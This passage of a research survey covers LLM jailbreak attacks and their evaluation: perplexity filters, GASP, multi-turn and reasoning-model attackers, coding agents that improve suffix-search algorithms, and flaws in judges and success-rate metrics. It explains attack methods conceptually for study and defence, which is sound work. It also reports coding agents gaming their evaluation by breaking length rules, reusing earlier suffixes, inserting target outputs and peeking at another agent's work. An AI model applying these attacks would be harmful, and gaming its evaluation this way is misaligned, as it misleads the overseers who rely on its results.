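| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 | 40.3 → 0 | 94.3 → 2.5 | 78.6 → 0 | 54.7 → 54.1 |
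| gpt-oss-20B | 0.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 10.7 → 9.4 |
| R2D2 | 1.3 | 0 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 | 8.8 → 0 | 22.0 → 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, protected | 0.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5.7 → 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B, protected | 0.0 | 0.6 → 0 | 1.6 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 23.9 → 18.2 |

Without the filter, the simple adaptive attack beat LatentBreak on eight of the 13 models in the full test, by as much as 63 points on Llama 3 8B. With the filter, the older attacks' success rates fell to almost zero, while LatentBreak's dropped only a few points.

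The filter caught AutoDAN even though its prompts read well. They were between 37 and 77 times as long as the original request, and a longer prompt has more windows, any of which may contain something unusual. LatentBreak usually made the request less than a third longer. A 200-token LARGO suffix contains 191 windows of ten tokens, so its low average perplexity doesn't show that it would pass the filter.

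The filter also weakened PAIR and TAP, whose prompts were six to eight times as long as the original request. On Vicuna 13B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 66% to 19% and TAP's from 70% to 15%. The original PAIR paper used an average-perplexity filter, which lowered PAIR's success rate by only a few points on the same model.

Mura and colleagues write that LatentBreak was the only method with more than negligible success against R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, and against the models with circuit breakers. For R2D2, this is true only among the white-box attacks. Without the filter, PAIR reached 57% on R2D2 and TAP 79%, compared with LatentBreak's 22%. With the filter, all three were within two points of each other. They did not run PAIR or TAP against the circuit breakers, so the results there show LatentBreak's advantage only over the other white-box attacks.

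The filter test also favors LatentBreak because the older attacks were not adapted to avoid the filter. Random search and GCG kept most of their success when they were adapted to the N-gram filter, though that filter may have been easier to pass. Adapting GCG worked much less well against the fixed-window filter of Jain and colleagues. It remains an open question how much success an adapted attack could regain against the sliding-window filter.

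A defender may also have trouble keeping the false alarm rate at 0.5%. A threshold set with 600 harmless prompts depends on the three most unusual ones. Real users write the kinds of unusual prompts that troubled Alon and Kamfonas, and a long pasted document gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm.

### GASP decides which suffix to test next

GASP needs only the target's replies. Like AdvPrompter, it trains a suffix generator, and it searches that generator's latent space, not the target's.

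Basani and Zhang first had a model without refusal training write readable suffixes for 519 AdvBench requests, and used most of these to teach the generator the general style. The rest of the training adapts it to a particular target:

1. The generator writes a set of suffixes for a request. The software turns each one into a vector by combining the generator's activations for its tokens.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how well each untested suffix will do, and how uncertain that prediction is, from the scores of suffixes with similar vectors.
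3. The software tests the suffix that offers the best combination of predicted success and uncertainty. Another language model scores the target's reply on 21 questions about its harmfulness, and the software updates the predictions.
4. When no untested suffix looks promising, the software fine-tunes the generator to prefer the suffixes that worked over those that didn't.

The search in steps 2 and 3 is an example of Bayesian optimization, which is useful when each test takes a lot of time or computation. Suppose the generator has written three suffixes for a pancake request, two about cooking classes and one about a family reunion. If one of the cooking-class suffixes fails, the Gaussian process predicts that the other will probably fail too, because their vectors are close together. Its prediction for the reunion suffix is much less certain, so the software tests that suffix next.

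The search saves queries by choosing a good order in which to test a fixed list of suffixes that the generator has already written. Basani and Zhang describe this as exploring a continuous space, though each point in the search stands for the nearest suffix on the list.

The table shows success rates in percent on 100 new requests, with StrongREJECT as the judge.

| Target | GASP, 1 attempt | GASP, 10 attempts | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts | PAIR | TAP |
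|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 84 | 48 | 71 | 61 | 67 |
| Falcon 7B | 53 | 99 | 51 | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 31 | 4 | 13 | 26 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 34 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 31 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

GASP's lead comes mostly from having ten attempts. With one attempt, it did worse than PAIR and TAP on every model except Llama 2. But PAIR and TAP query the target many times within what the table counts as a single attempt, while GASP uses most of its queries during training, so neither the one-attempt nor the ten-attempt results are a fair comparison.

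GASP beat AdvPrompter on all five models here, but not on HarmBench. With ten attempts there, AdvPrompter scored 76% on Mistral and 39% on Llama 2, while GASP scored 72% and 38%. These HarmBench rates come from GASP's own scoring system, which also guided its training and is more lenient than StrongREJECT. On Llama 2 with ten attempts, GASP's rate is 31% under StrongREJECT and 64% under its own system.

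When Basani and Zhang removed the Bayesian search and the fine-tuning that depends on it, the generator did much worse, especially on Mistral and Falcon. Measuring how much the vectors themselves help would require replacing the search with random choices from the same list while keeping the fine-tuning and the number of queries the same.

An attacker can use GASP on closed models, which is a practical advantage over PEO, LARGO and LatentBreak. Basani and Zhang report success rates of 47% on GPT-4o and 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a total cost of about $5.

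*SALSA* (November 2026) describes a generator that can produce new suffixes. It trains an encoder to compress successful suffixes into vectors that follow a standard bell-shaped distribution, and a decoder to turn vectors back into suffixes. Drawing a random vector from that distribution and decoding it gives a new suffix with no further search. Like AmpleGCG, this method learns from suffixes that another attack has already found, so it needs an initial supply of working suffixes, which it can then make larger and more varied.

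## 2025 to 2026: reasoning models and coding agents as attackers

PAIR runs each line of attack for at most three turns and sends every prompt to the target in a new conversation. From 2025, researchers gave general-purpose models more of the attacker's work. Some used reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to hold whole conversations with a target. Others used coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, to improve the algorithms that search for suffixes.

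### Approaching the request over several messages

Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, is a multi-turn attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. An attacker might ask our pancake model what cooks in 1900 put in their pancakes, then ask for the quantities. Tempest later added a tree search. It tries several next messages at each turn and continues the conversations in which the target has revealed the most, much as TAP does with single prompts.

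*AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack of this kind, succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the gain to the attacker learning from earlier replies and gradually weakening the target's defenses. But five turns also give the attacker more chances, and five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the conversation may still help, but the two percentages don't show by how much.

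*MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method may beat another because it has better prompts, a better rule for when to retry or change direction, or just a larger search budget. Budget does seem to matter. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave four attacks the same number of queries, and PAIR and TAP beat Crescendo overall, although Crescendo did better on the more robust targets. They think Crescendo's original results owed much to the strength of its attacker model, GPT-4.

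### Four reasoning models against nine targets

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested how well a strong attacker model can jailbreak other models without an elaborate attack method. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B.

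They wrote 70 harmful requests with Grok 3's help, ten in each of seven categories, and checked them by hand. The attacker received one request as its goal, along with instructions on persuasion and handling refusals. Each conversation began with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns with no human involvement. The attacker could plan in a scratchpad that the target never saw. Running all 70 requests with each pairing of four attackers and nine targets produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

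Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5. A score of 5 required detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, a stricter standard than HarmBench's "clear attempt". Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they sometimes graded their own replies. The judges' average scores still agreed closely with those of the three researchers on a sample of 100 replies.

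### What the 97.14% counts

The study's headline result is a jailbreak success rate of 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests got at least one top-scoring reply across all targets and conversations. Each request had 360 chances, because it was tried with 36 pairings of attacker and target that produced ten replies each. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of a top score, about 97% of the requests would get at least one.

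The results are very different when counted by reply. The share of replies that received the top score ranged from 2.3% in the drugs category to 7.9% in the cybercrime category. These figures understate the attack's strength because the early messages in a conversation are meant to be harmless. Neither count gives the chance that a particular attacker will break a particular target, which a developer would most want to know.

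The results for each attacker also pool all nine targets:

| Attacker | Requests with a top score from any target | Average score of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |

Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or mixed up its role and argued for safety. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had a harmful answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which explains why it had the highest average score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

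The targets differed even more. These figures pool the four attackers:

| Target | Requests with a top score from any attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two of the 70 requests, even with four attackers and 40 replies per request. With so few requests, the 95% intervals are wide. Claude's runs from 0.8% to 9.8%, according to the study's August 2025 preprint, and GPT-4o's from about 50% to 72%.

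### Was it the reasoning?

As a first control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, giving answers with the highest possible harm score to three of them. The requests alone were clearly not enough to jailbreak the targets, but the comparison is uneven because each target had 40 chances per request in the main experiment and apparently only one here. The direct test was also a poor predictor of which model would resist persuasion. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted best in the main experiment but had the third-highest average harm score here, at 0.46.

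The journal version adds a second control, with DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, as the attacker. It received the same instructions as the others and attacked all nine targets with a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies got the top score, and the average was 0.89. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from the same base model, averaged 1.85 in the main experiment, so this is good evidence that reasoning training helped. Hagendorff and colleagues call reasoning essential, but it isn't sufficient, because in their own results the reasoning model Qwen3 235B averaged 0.55, less than DeepSeek-V3.

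The attack didn't seem to work when the researchers replaced the attackers' full instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target. The full instructions suggested persuasive strategies, and the attackers mostly stuck to these. They used flattery or built rapport in 85% of their messages, and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. The attackers worked autonomously during the conversation, but people supplied much of the know-how, as they do in PAIR.

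A simple defense worked surprisingly well. The researchers appended a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had pushed toward harmful content. In a test with ten requests and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, five of 900 replies got the top score, and the average score fell to 0.86, about the same as for the attacker without reasoning. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder makes a target refuse harmless requests.

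### The alignment regression thesis

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that progress in AI may make models less safe overall, because more capable models are also better attackers. Each new generation could break the safeguards of earlier, weaker models, even if more capable models are easier to align, as many researchers expect. They call this an "alignment regression".

Their experiment can't test this claim directly, because it has only four attackers, from four companies, and doesn't compare successive generations of any of them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues come much closer, with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion attack on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts for each request. Models with safety training often refuse to attack others, so the researchers first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples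 to remove their refusals. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. More capable models were also harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. The researchers therefore model success as a function of the gap between the two. If $a$ is the attacker's exam score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, then

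$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For the median curve across targets, $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, which gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
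|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

The second row shows the alignment regression, in which a model that stays in service becomes much easier to break as attackers improve. In the third row, the target has improved as much as the attacker, and the success rate returns to its starting level. On this evidence, stronger attackers make old models less safe, but they don't make each new generation less safe than the last.

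The curve's predictions for frontier attackers are extrapolations, because the strongest attacker tested scored about 62% on the exam, lower than every closed target. The exam score is also a rough measure of attacking ability. Attack success correlated more strongly with social science scores than with science and engineering scores, which may mean that persuasion is the skill that matters. Training a weak model specifically to attack, as AdvPrompter does, could also make it a stronger attacker than its exam score suggests.

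Safety training can also move a model off the curve. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. The researchers suggest that the Llama 2 models were prone to refusing in general and that Llama 3 8B had probably been through adversarial training. Similarly, Hagendorff and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was one of their most resistant targets, even though it was older than most of the others. A model's resistance seems to depend a good deal on its developer's choices.

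For an attacker with access to the weights, a larger model mostly means more optimization. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a white-box suffix attack that eventually succeeded on every request to all 40 open models tested. In the Qwen2.5 family, it needed an average of about two rounds of optimization for the smallest model and 56 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Reasoning does not reliably protect the target either. Fortune (2025) reported on an attack called Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which uses the target's reasoning steps to hide a harmful request. It succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests on commercial models.

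Although more capable models may be harder to jailbreak, they also give better answers once jailbroken. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

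### Agents that write the search algorithm

In all these attacks, the attacker model writes the text that the target reads. A coding agent can write the program that finds the text. To attack the pancake model, a reasoning model would chat with it about breakfast until it revealed the recipe. A coding agent would instead take a search program such as GCG, change the code, measure whether the new version finds better suffixes, and repeat. Once the program is finished, anyone can run it on new requests without the agent.

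Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, set up such a loop, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Code. They gave the agents a library of 33 published methods, from the universal triggers of 2019 to attacks from 2026. Each agent studied these, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and started again. Every algorithm had the same computing budget per run, so an agent couldn't improve its score by searching longer. The agent subscriptions cost between $20 and $200, and each run also used five A100 graphics processors.

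The main target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes it as an open-weight reasoning model that labels content according to a policy the user supplies, so it can serve as a filter for another model. A successful suffix makes it label a dangerous request as harmless. The success rate is therefore the share of requests that get past the filter, and doesn't measure whether a chatbot would then answer them. The test requests were 40 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from *ClearHarm* (2025), a dataset of 179 prompts chosen because they have no plausible harmless use.

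In the November 2026 version of the paper, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded on 32 of the 40 requests (80%) and the best existing method on 19 (47.5%). The 95% margin on that difference is about 20 percentage points either way. The lead is too large to be chance, but picking the best of many versions of the algorithm may have inflated it somewhat.

All the algorithms are white-box attacks. The suffixes that worked on the safety model were mostly unreadable, so a perplexity filter might catch them.

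### Why the figure rose from 40% to 80%

An earlier abstract gave much lower figures for the same target, 40% for the agents' best algorithm and at most 10% for existing methods. The revised paper doesn't appear to explain the change. Its main results list one of the agents' algorithms at 75%, but an appendix still lists it at 40%. The evaluation probably changed, since the algorithm was the same and the results for existing methods also rose. The 80% figure is for a different algorithm, apparently from a second run.

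The agents' lead in percentage points is about the same in both versions, but the ratio fell from at least four to one to less than two to one. The claim that the agents did "four times as well" is therefore outdated.

A second experiment changed in a similar way. The agents developed algorithms that force small models to output random tokens, a task unrelated to safety. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. The agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases in both versions of the paper, but the best competing result rose from 56% to 82% in the new version, where the competitors include existing methods with carefully tuned settings.

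### How much was new

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues write that they saw no fundamental algorithmic novelty in the agents' methods. The agents most often merged parts of two or more published methods, and most later versions changed only the settings. The new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. In the experiment with random tokens, Claude Code and an agent using the open model Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination of two known methods, with different settings.

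To see how much the library contributed, the researchers also ran agents that had only GCG to start from. The library's effect is hard to isolate, however. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, found that a Claude Code run was using the same processors, looked at Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers had to rewind the Codex run to before this happened. Even without such leaks, agents that aren't given the library can still draw on earlier attacks, because the published papers are probably in their training data.

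The agents also found ways to improve their scores without finding better attacks. In one run of 189 versions against the safety model, Claude Code stopped making real improvements after about 95. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for favorable random starting points and began each run from the previous run's best suffix. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the suffixes did no better on requests outside the search. In the random-token task, Codex took only eight attempts to start putting the desired output into the starting input. The researchers excluded these versions from the main comparison. Anyone who uses agents this way will need a separate test set and someone to read the code.

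Much of what the agents achieved came from careful tuning of old methods. The table gives the average loss across five models on new targets in the random-token task. A lower loss means the algorithm came closer to forcing the desired output.

| Algorithm | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 |
| Best existing method, default settings | 3.23 |
| Best existing method, tuned | 2.51 |
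| Best agent-written algorithm | 1.85 |

An automatic tuning program with 100 trials per method closed about half the gap between the best existing method and the best agent-written one. Once tuned, GCG, by then three years old, matched the best of its successors at their default settings. On Llama 2, tuned GCG reached a loss of 3.05, lower than the 3.97 of the best agent-written algorithm in the comparison.

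This ranking applies only to the search algorithms. The researchers removed the parts of each method designed for jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals, so a method that ranks low here may still be a good attack. They advise anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with tuned baselines, because an attack that beats GCG at its default settings may not beat a tuned version.

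## 2025 to 2026: whether reported success rates can be trusted and compared

Published success rates for the same baseline vary widely, even on the same target. The table lists success rates, in percent, for GCG, PAIR and the genetic-algorithm AutoDAN against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last row comes from *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 17 attacks on nine models.

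| Paper | Requests | Judge | Plain request | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 2023 | AdvBench | any reasonable attempt | – | 56 | – | – |
| AutoDAN, 2023 | 520 from AdvBench | refusal phrases | – | 45 | 61 | – |
| PAIR, 2023 | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | – | 2 | – | 4 |
| HarmBench, 2024 | 200 of its own | trained classifier | 0 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| JailbreakBench, 2024 | 100 of its own | Llama 3 70B | – | 3 | – | 0 |
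| LARGO, 2025 | 200 from AdvBench | refusal phrases | – | 39 | 18 | – |
| LatentBreak, 2025 | 159 from HarmBench | automatic judge | 0 | 32.7 | 0 | – |
| Chu and colleagues, 2025 | 160 of their own | GPT-4 Turbo | 31 | 56 | 58 | 48 |

The choice of requests explains part of this. Llama 2 answered 31% of the plain questions from Chu and colleagues, but none of those in HarmBench or LatentBreak. If we subtract these rates, GCG adds 25, 34.5 and 32.7 percentage points in the three papers, which is fairly consistent. AutoDAN's results still differ after the same subtraction, with a gain of 27 points in one paper and almost nothing in the other two.

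Many of the 160 questions are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point to questions in the "Adult Content" category that ask for tips on using dating apps or about the subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten questions on political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. In six of the 16 categories, the nine models answered about 85% of the plain questions on average, compared with 15% in the other ten. The attacks did worse than the plain questions in all six. For questions about disclosing the use of AI, the rate fell from 94% to 67%.

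The choice of judge also affects the success rate, but it can't explain the 2% in the PAIR paper. Correcting for the jailbreaks that Llama Guard misses raises that figure only to about 4%. JailbreakBench found 3% on the same requests with a judge that missed very few jailbreaks.

The system prompt is a more likely cause of the largest gaps. It had a large effect when Arditi and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusal direction. Liu and colleagues left it out of AutoDAN's main tests, and that omission may explain much of the fall from 61% to almost zero.

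The papers also differ in response length, how they set up GCG and when they stop it. None of the eight varies all these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Judges that disagree about the same responses

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six judges on two sets of responses that people had labeled. One set has 400 responses from four models under five attacks, including refusals. The other has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks, excluding explicit refusals. HarmBench's judge is a trained classifier, but the other five are procedures that any capable language model can carry out, so the study ran all five on the same version of Qwen3.8.

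JADES, a judge from 2025, agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. For a pancake recipe, these might be the ingredients (weight 0.3), the quantities (0.4) and the cooking method (0.3). A response that only listed the ingredients, but did so perfectly, would score 0.3, which is above the 0.25 threshold for at least partial success.

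StrongREJECT's prompted judge came second, with 89.5% on the first set and 93.0% on the second. HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3% on the first set. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse, and 35% of the responses it flagged in the second set weren't jailbreaks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the second set, in *JailMeter*, to test their own judge. JailMeter shortens a response before judging it. One language-model agent extracts the parts that bear on the request, and two others rate the extract for relevance and conciseness. The cycle repeats as long as the combined rating improves, and then a final agent decides whether the extract answers the request completely. If our pancake model hid three lines of recipe in a long story about a baker, the final agent would ideally see only those three lines. That agent would reject the bare list of ingredients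 that JADES accepts.

Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.3% for JailMeter and at most 80.9% for eight existing judges. But only 73 of the 330 responses are successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would score 78%. A judge based on Llama Guard got that score and detected none of the jailbreaks.

StrongREJECT's results on these 330 responses also depended heavily on the underlying language model. With GPT-4o mini, it caught only 26% of the real jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real jailbreaks caught with the share of flagged responses that are real, was 37.5%. With Qwen3.8, the same rubric had an F1 score of 85.0%. Naming StrongREJECT alone therefore doesn't fully specify a paper's judge. JailMeter also did worse in the later study than in its own paper, since JADES beat it there with 95.2%. The JADES and JailMeter teams each created one of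 the two datasets, so each judge may have had an advantage on its own team's dataset.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Its researchers tested four open models with plain requests and with GCG, PAIR and two other attacks. People then labeled 6,642 of the responses that StrongREJECT's trained classifier had flagged, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, apparently because it swapped two percentages.) The figure is low even though the labelers counted partial compliance and malicious code that wouldn't run as harmful. Four other judges then rated a selection of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, and were right little more than half the time.

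The title overstates the problem for judges in general. One judge had already flagged every response in the test, so the selection left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. This probably explains most of the difference from the 88% to 92% above. But a reported success rate is the share of responses that a judge flags, so wrong flags inflate it directly. Voting among several judges doesn't solve the problem, because when all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining one usually was too.

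Errors can also distort a comparison between two targets even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack really succeeds on half the requests to each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. These rates fit their example:

| Target | True success rate | Real jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Reported success rate |
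|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks less safe only because the judge classifies its responses differently. Similarly, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's responses because of the way it declined harmful requests, but they rarely made this mistake on other models. The same problem can arise when comparing attacks, since a gibberish suffix may produce confused answers that a judge misclassifies as harmful.

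### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

An attack with a 2% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 90 independent tries 84% of the time, and false alarms add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts will report a success in about 60% of searches where all 90 tries fail. Suppose an attack really works once in 1,000 tries and the same judge catches every real success. After 90 tries per request, the true success rate is 9%, but the reported rate is 63%.

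These figures assume that the attempts and the judge's errors are independent, but PAIR's attempts aren't. The judge's errors may also be concentrated on certain requests, which would lower the number of requests with a false success.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack got far more attempts than the other. That attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies sampling settings such as temperature. Its paper reports an 89% success rate on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, against 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

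To find out whether the settings themselves helped, they drew 49 responses to each of 100 plain requests under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success, however, rose with the temperature. Two invented requests show how this can happen:

| Temperature | Request 1, single try | Request 2, single try | Average, single try | At least one success in 49 tries |
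|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 0% | 20% | 1 of 2 requests |
| High | 30% | 10% | 20% | almost certainly both |

The higher temperature makes the first request harder and the second one possible, and over 49 tries only the second change has much effect.

They also sent the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues to the small Llama 2 without any attack, 50 times each at a temperature of 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best attack in the original comparison had reached 88%, with a different judge and a similar number of attempts. Harmless questions probably inflate both figures, but a new attack should still have to beat this control.

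One remedy is to report two numbers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) samples several responses to each prompt and calculates the average and highest judge scores. The average estimates the result of a single attempt, while the maximum shows whether an attacker who tries repeatedly could succeed.

### Best-of-N and the limits of extrapolation

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies almost entirely on repetition. It randomly changes characters in a request, sends many altered copies to the target and checks the replies for a harmful response. It needs no attacker model and no access to the target's weights.

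Best-of-N is also unusually prone to false alarms. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which allowed it up to 10,000 tries per request, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that the attack worked is 22% with one flagged response and 71% with five.

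Ten thousand tries per request are expensive, so researchers would like to predict the result from a smaller run. Earlier work suggested a power law, in which each doubling of the number of tries reduces the share of requests that still resist by the same factor. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenges this with a model borrowed from physics. The probability that one altered copy of a request succeeds is

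$$p = \min\left(1, e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a barrier that depends on the request, $\eta$ is a second barrier that varies randomly between copies, and $T$ is the temperature. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, the probability is 5% at a temperature of 1 and 8% at a temperature of 2. With one response per copy, the success rate after $N$ copies is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \left\langle 1 - (1 - \bar{p})^N \right\rangle$$

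where $\bar{p}$ is a request's average success probability over all its possible copies, and the angle brackets denote an average over requests. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary within and between requests.

In this model, no single power law fits the whole curve, and the measurements are consistent with that. At two tries, the local exponent was about 0.1, so doubling the number of tries would succeed on only 7% of the requests that had failed so far. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, the exponent rose above 2, so doubling would succeed on at least three quarters of the remaining requests.

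Biroli fitted the five numbers to results from at most 100 copies per request on two Qwen models and predicted the results for up to 10,000. The predicted share of requests that still resisted was typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the measured share. An earlier formula was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most experiments added noise to the input embeddings instead of changing characters, though a check with character changes gave the same general pattern.

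The model also implies that the safety ranking of two targets can reverse as the number of tries grows, which a success rate measured at a single number of tries can't show. If one target's barriers vary widely between requests, an attacker succeeds quickly on some requests but may need a huge number of tries for the hardest. A target whose barriers are all about the same height can look safer than that one after ten tries and less safe after 10,000.

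The absolute rates remain uncertain because the judges make errors. On the same completions, a judge called Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 completions, people agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. They also rated as harmful 3% of the completions that neither judge had flagged (95% interval 1% to 9%). Since neither judge flagged about 95% of all completions, they may well have missed more harmful answers than they caught.

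### Whether the jailbroken answer is any good

A judge can score a jailbreak as successful even when the instructions it produces are wrong, because neither HarmBench nor StrongREJECT requires an answer to be correct.

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse questions with easily checked answers, such as questions in mathematics or biology, then measured whether jailbreaks could recover the correct answers. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not represent real malicious requests. But checking the accuracy of answers to real malicious requests would require experts and could be dangerous.

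Zhu and colleagues found smaller losses of quality on more capable Claude models across five biology benchmarks. Quality still fell more on tasks that required a lot of reasoning, and it also fell substantially in a preliminary test of longer agent tasks. The strongest known attacks can already get past deployed safeguards with no meaningful loss of quality. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on loss of quality as a safeguard for frontier models.

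These losses don't show how often a jailbreak works. The study measured quality separately from success in bypassing safeguards, and most of its 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the classifiers that currently protect deployed models. Estimating the danger would require measuring both quality and success rate for the same attack, target and task.

### Large head-to-head comparisons

Testing many attacks under the same rules removes some of these problems. The table below gives success rates from Chu and colleagues, in percent. GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter could attack only the five open models that ran locally, so the first column gives each method's average over those five.

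| Attack | Five open models | All nine models | With eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple adaptive attack | 85 | 87 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 70 | – | 0 |
| GCG | 57 | – | 2 |
| TAP | 57 | 65 | 19 |
| PAIR | 53 | 64 | 16 |
| AdvPrompter | 34 | – | 4 |
| Plain request | 40 | 42 | – |

On the five models where both methods were tested, GCG's average success rate is four points higher than PAIR's. The paper's overall averages are 64% for PAIR and 57% for GCG, but PAIR's includes four models that GCG was not tested on. Most methods succeed only modestly more often than the plain requests, and AdvPrompter succeeds less often.

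The ranking of the attacks changed completely once the defenses were on. The simple adaptive attack, which ranked first without them, fell to a success rate of zero. A small classifier called Prompt Guard was enough to stop it and AutoDAN, because both start from hand-written jailbreaks with recognizable patterns. PAIR and TAP write more varied prompts, and some still got through. Chu and colleagues suggest that researchers give more attention to attacks that don't need a hand-written jailbreak to start from. However, they didn't measure how many ordinary requests the eight defenses would block. An attacker who knew about Prompt Guard might also search for templates that pass it.

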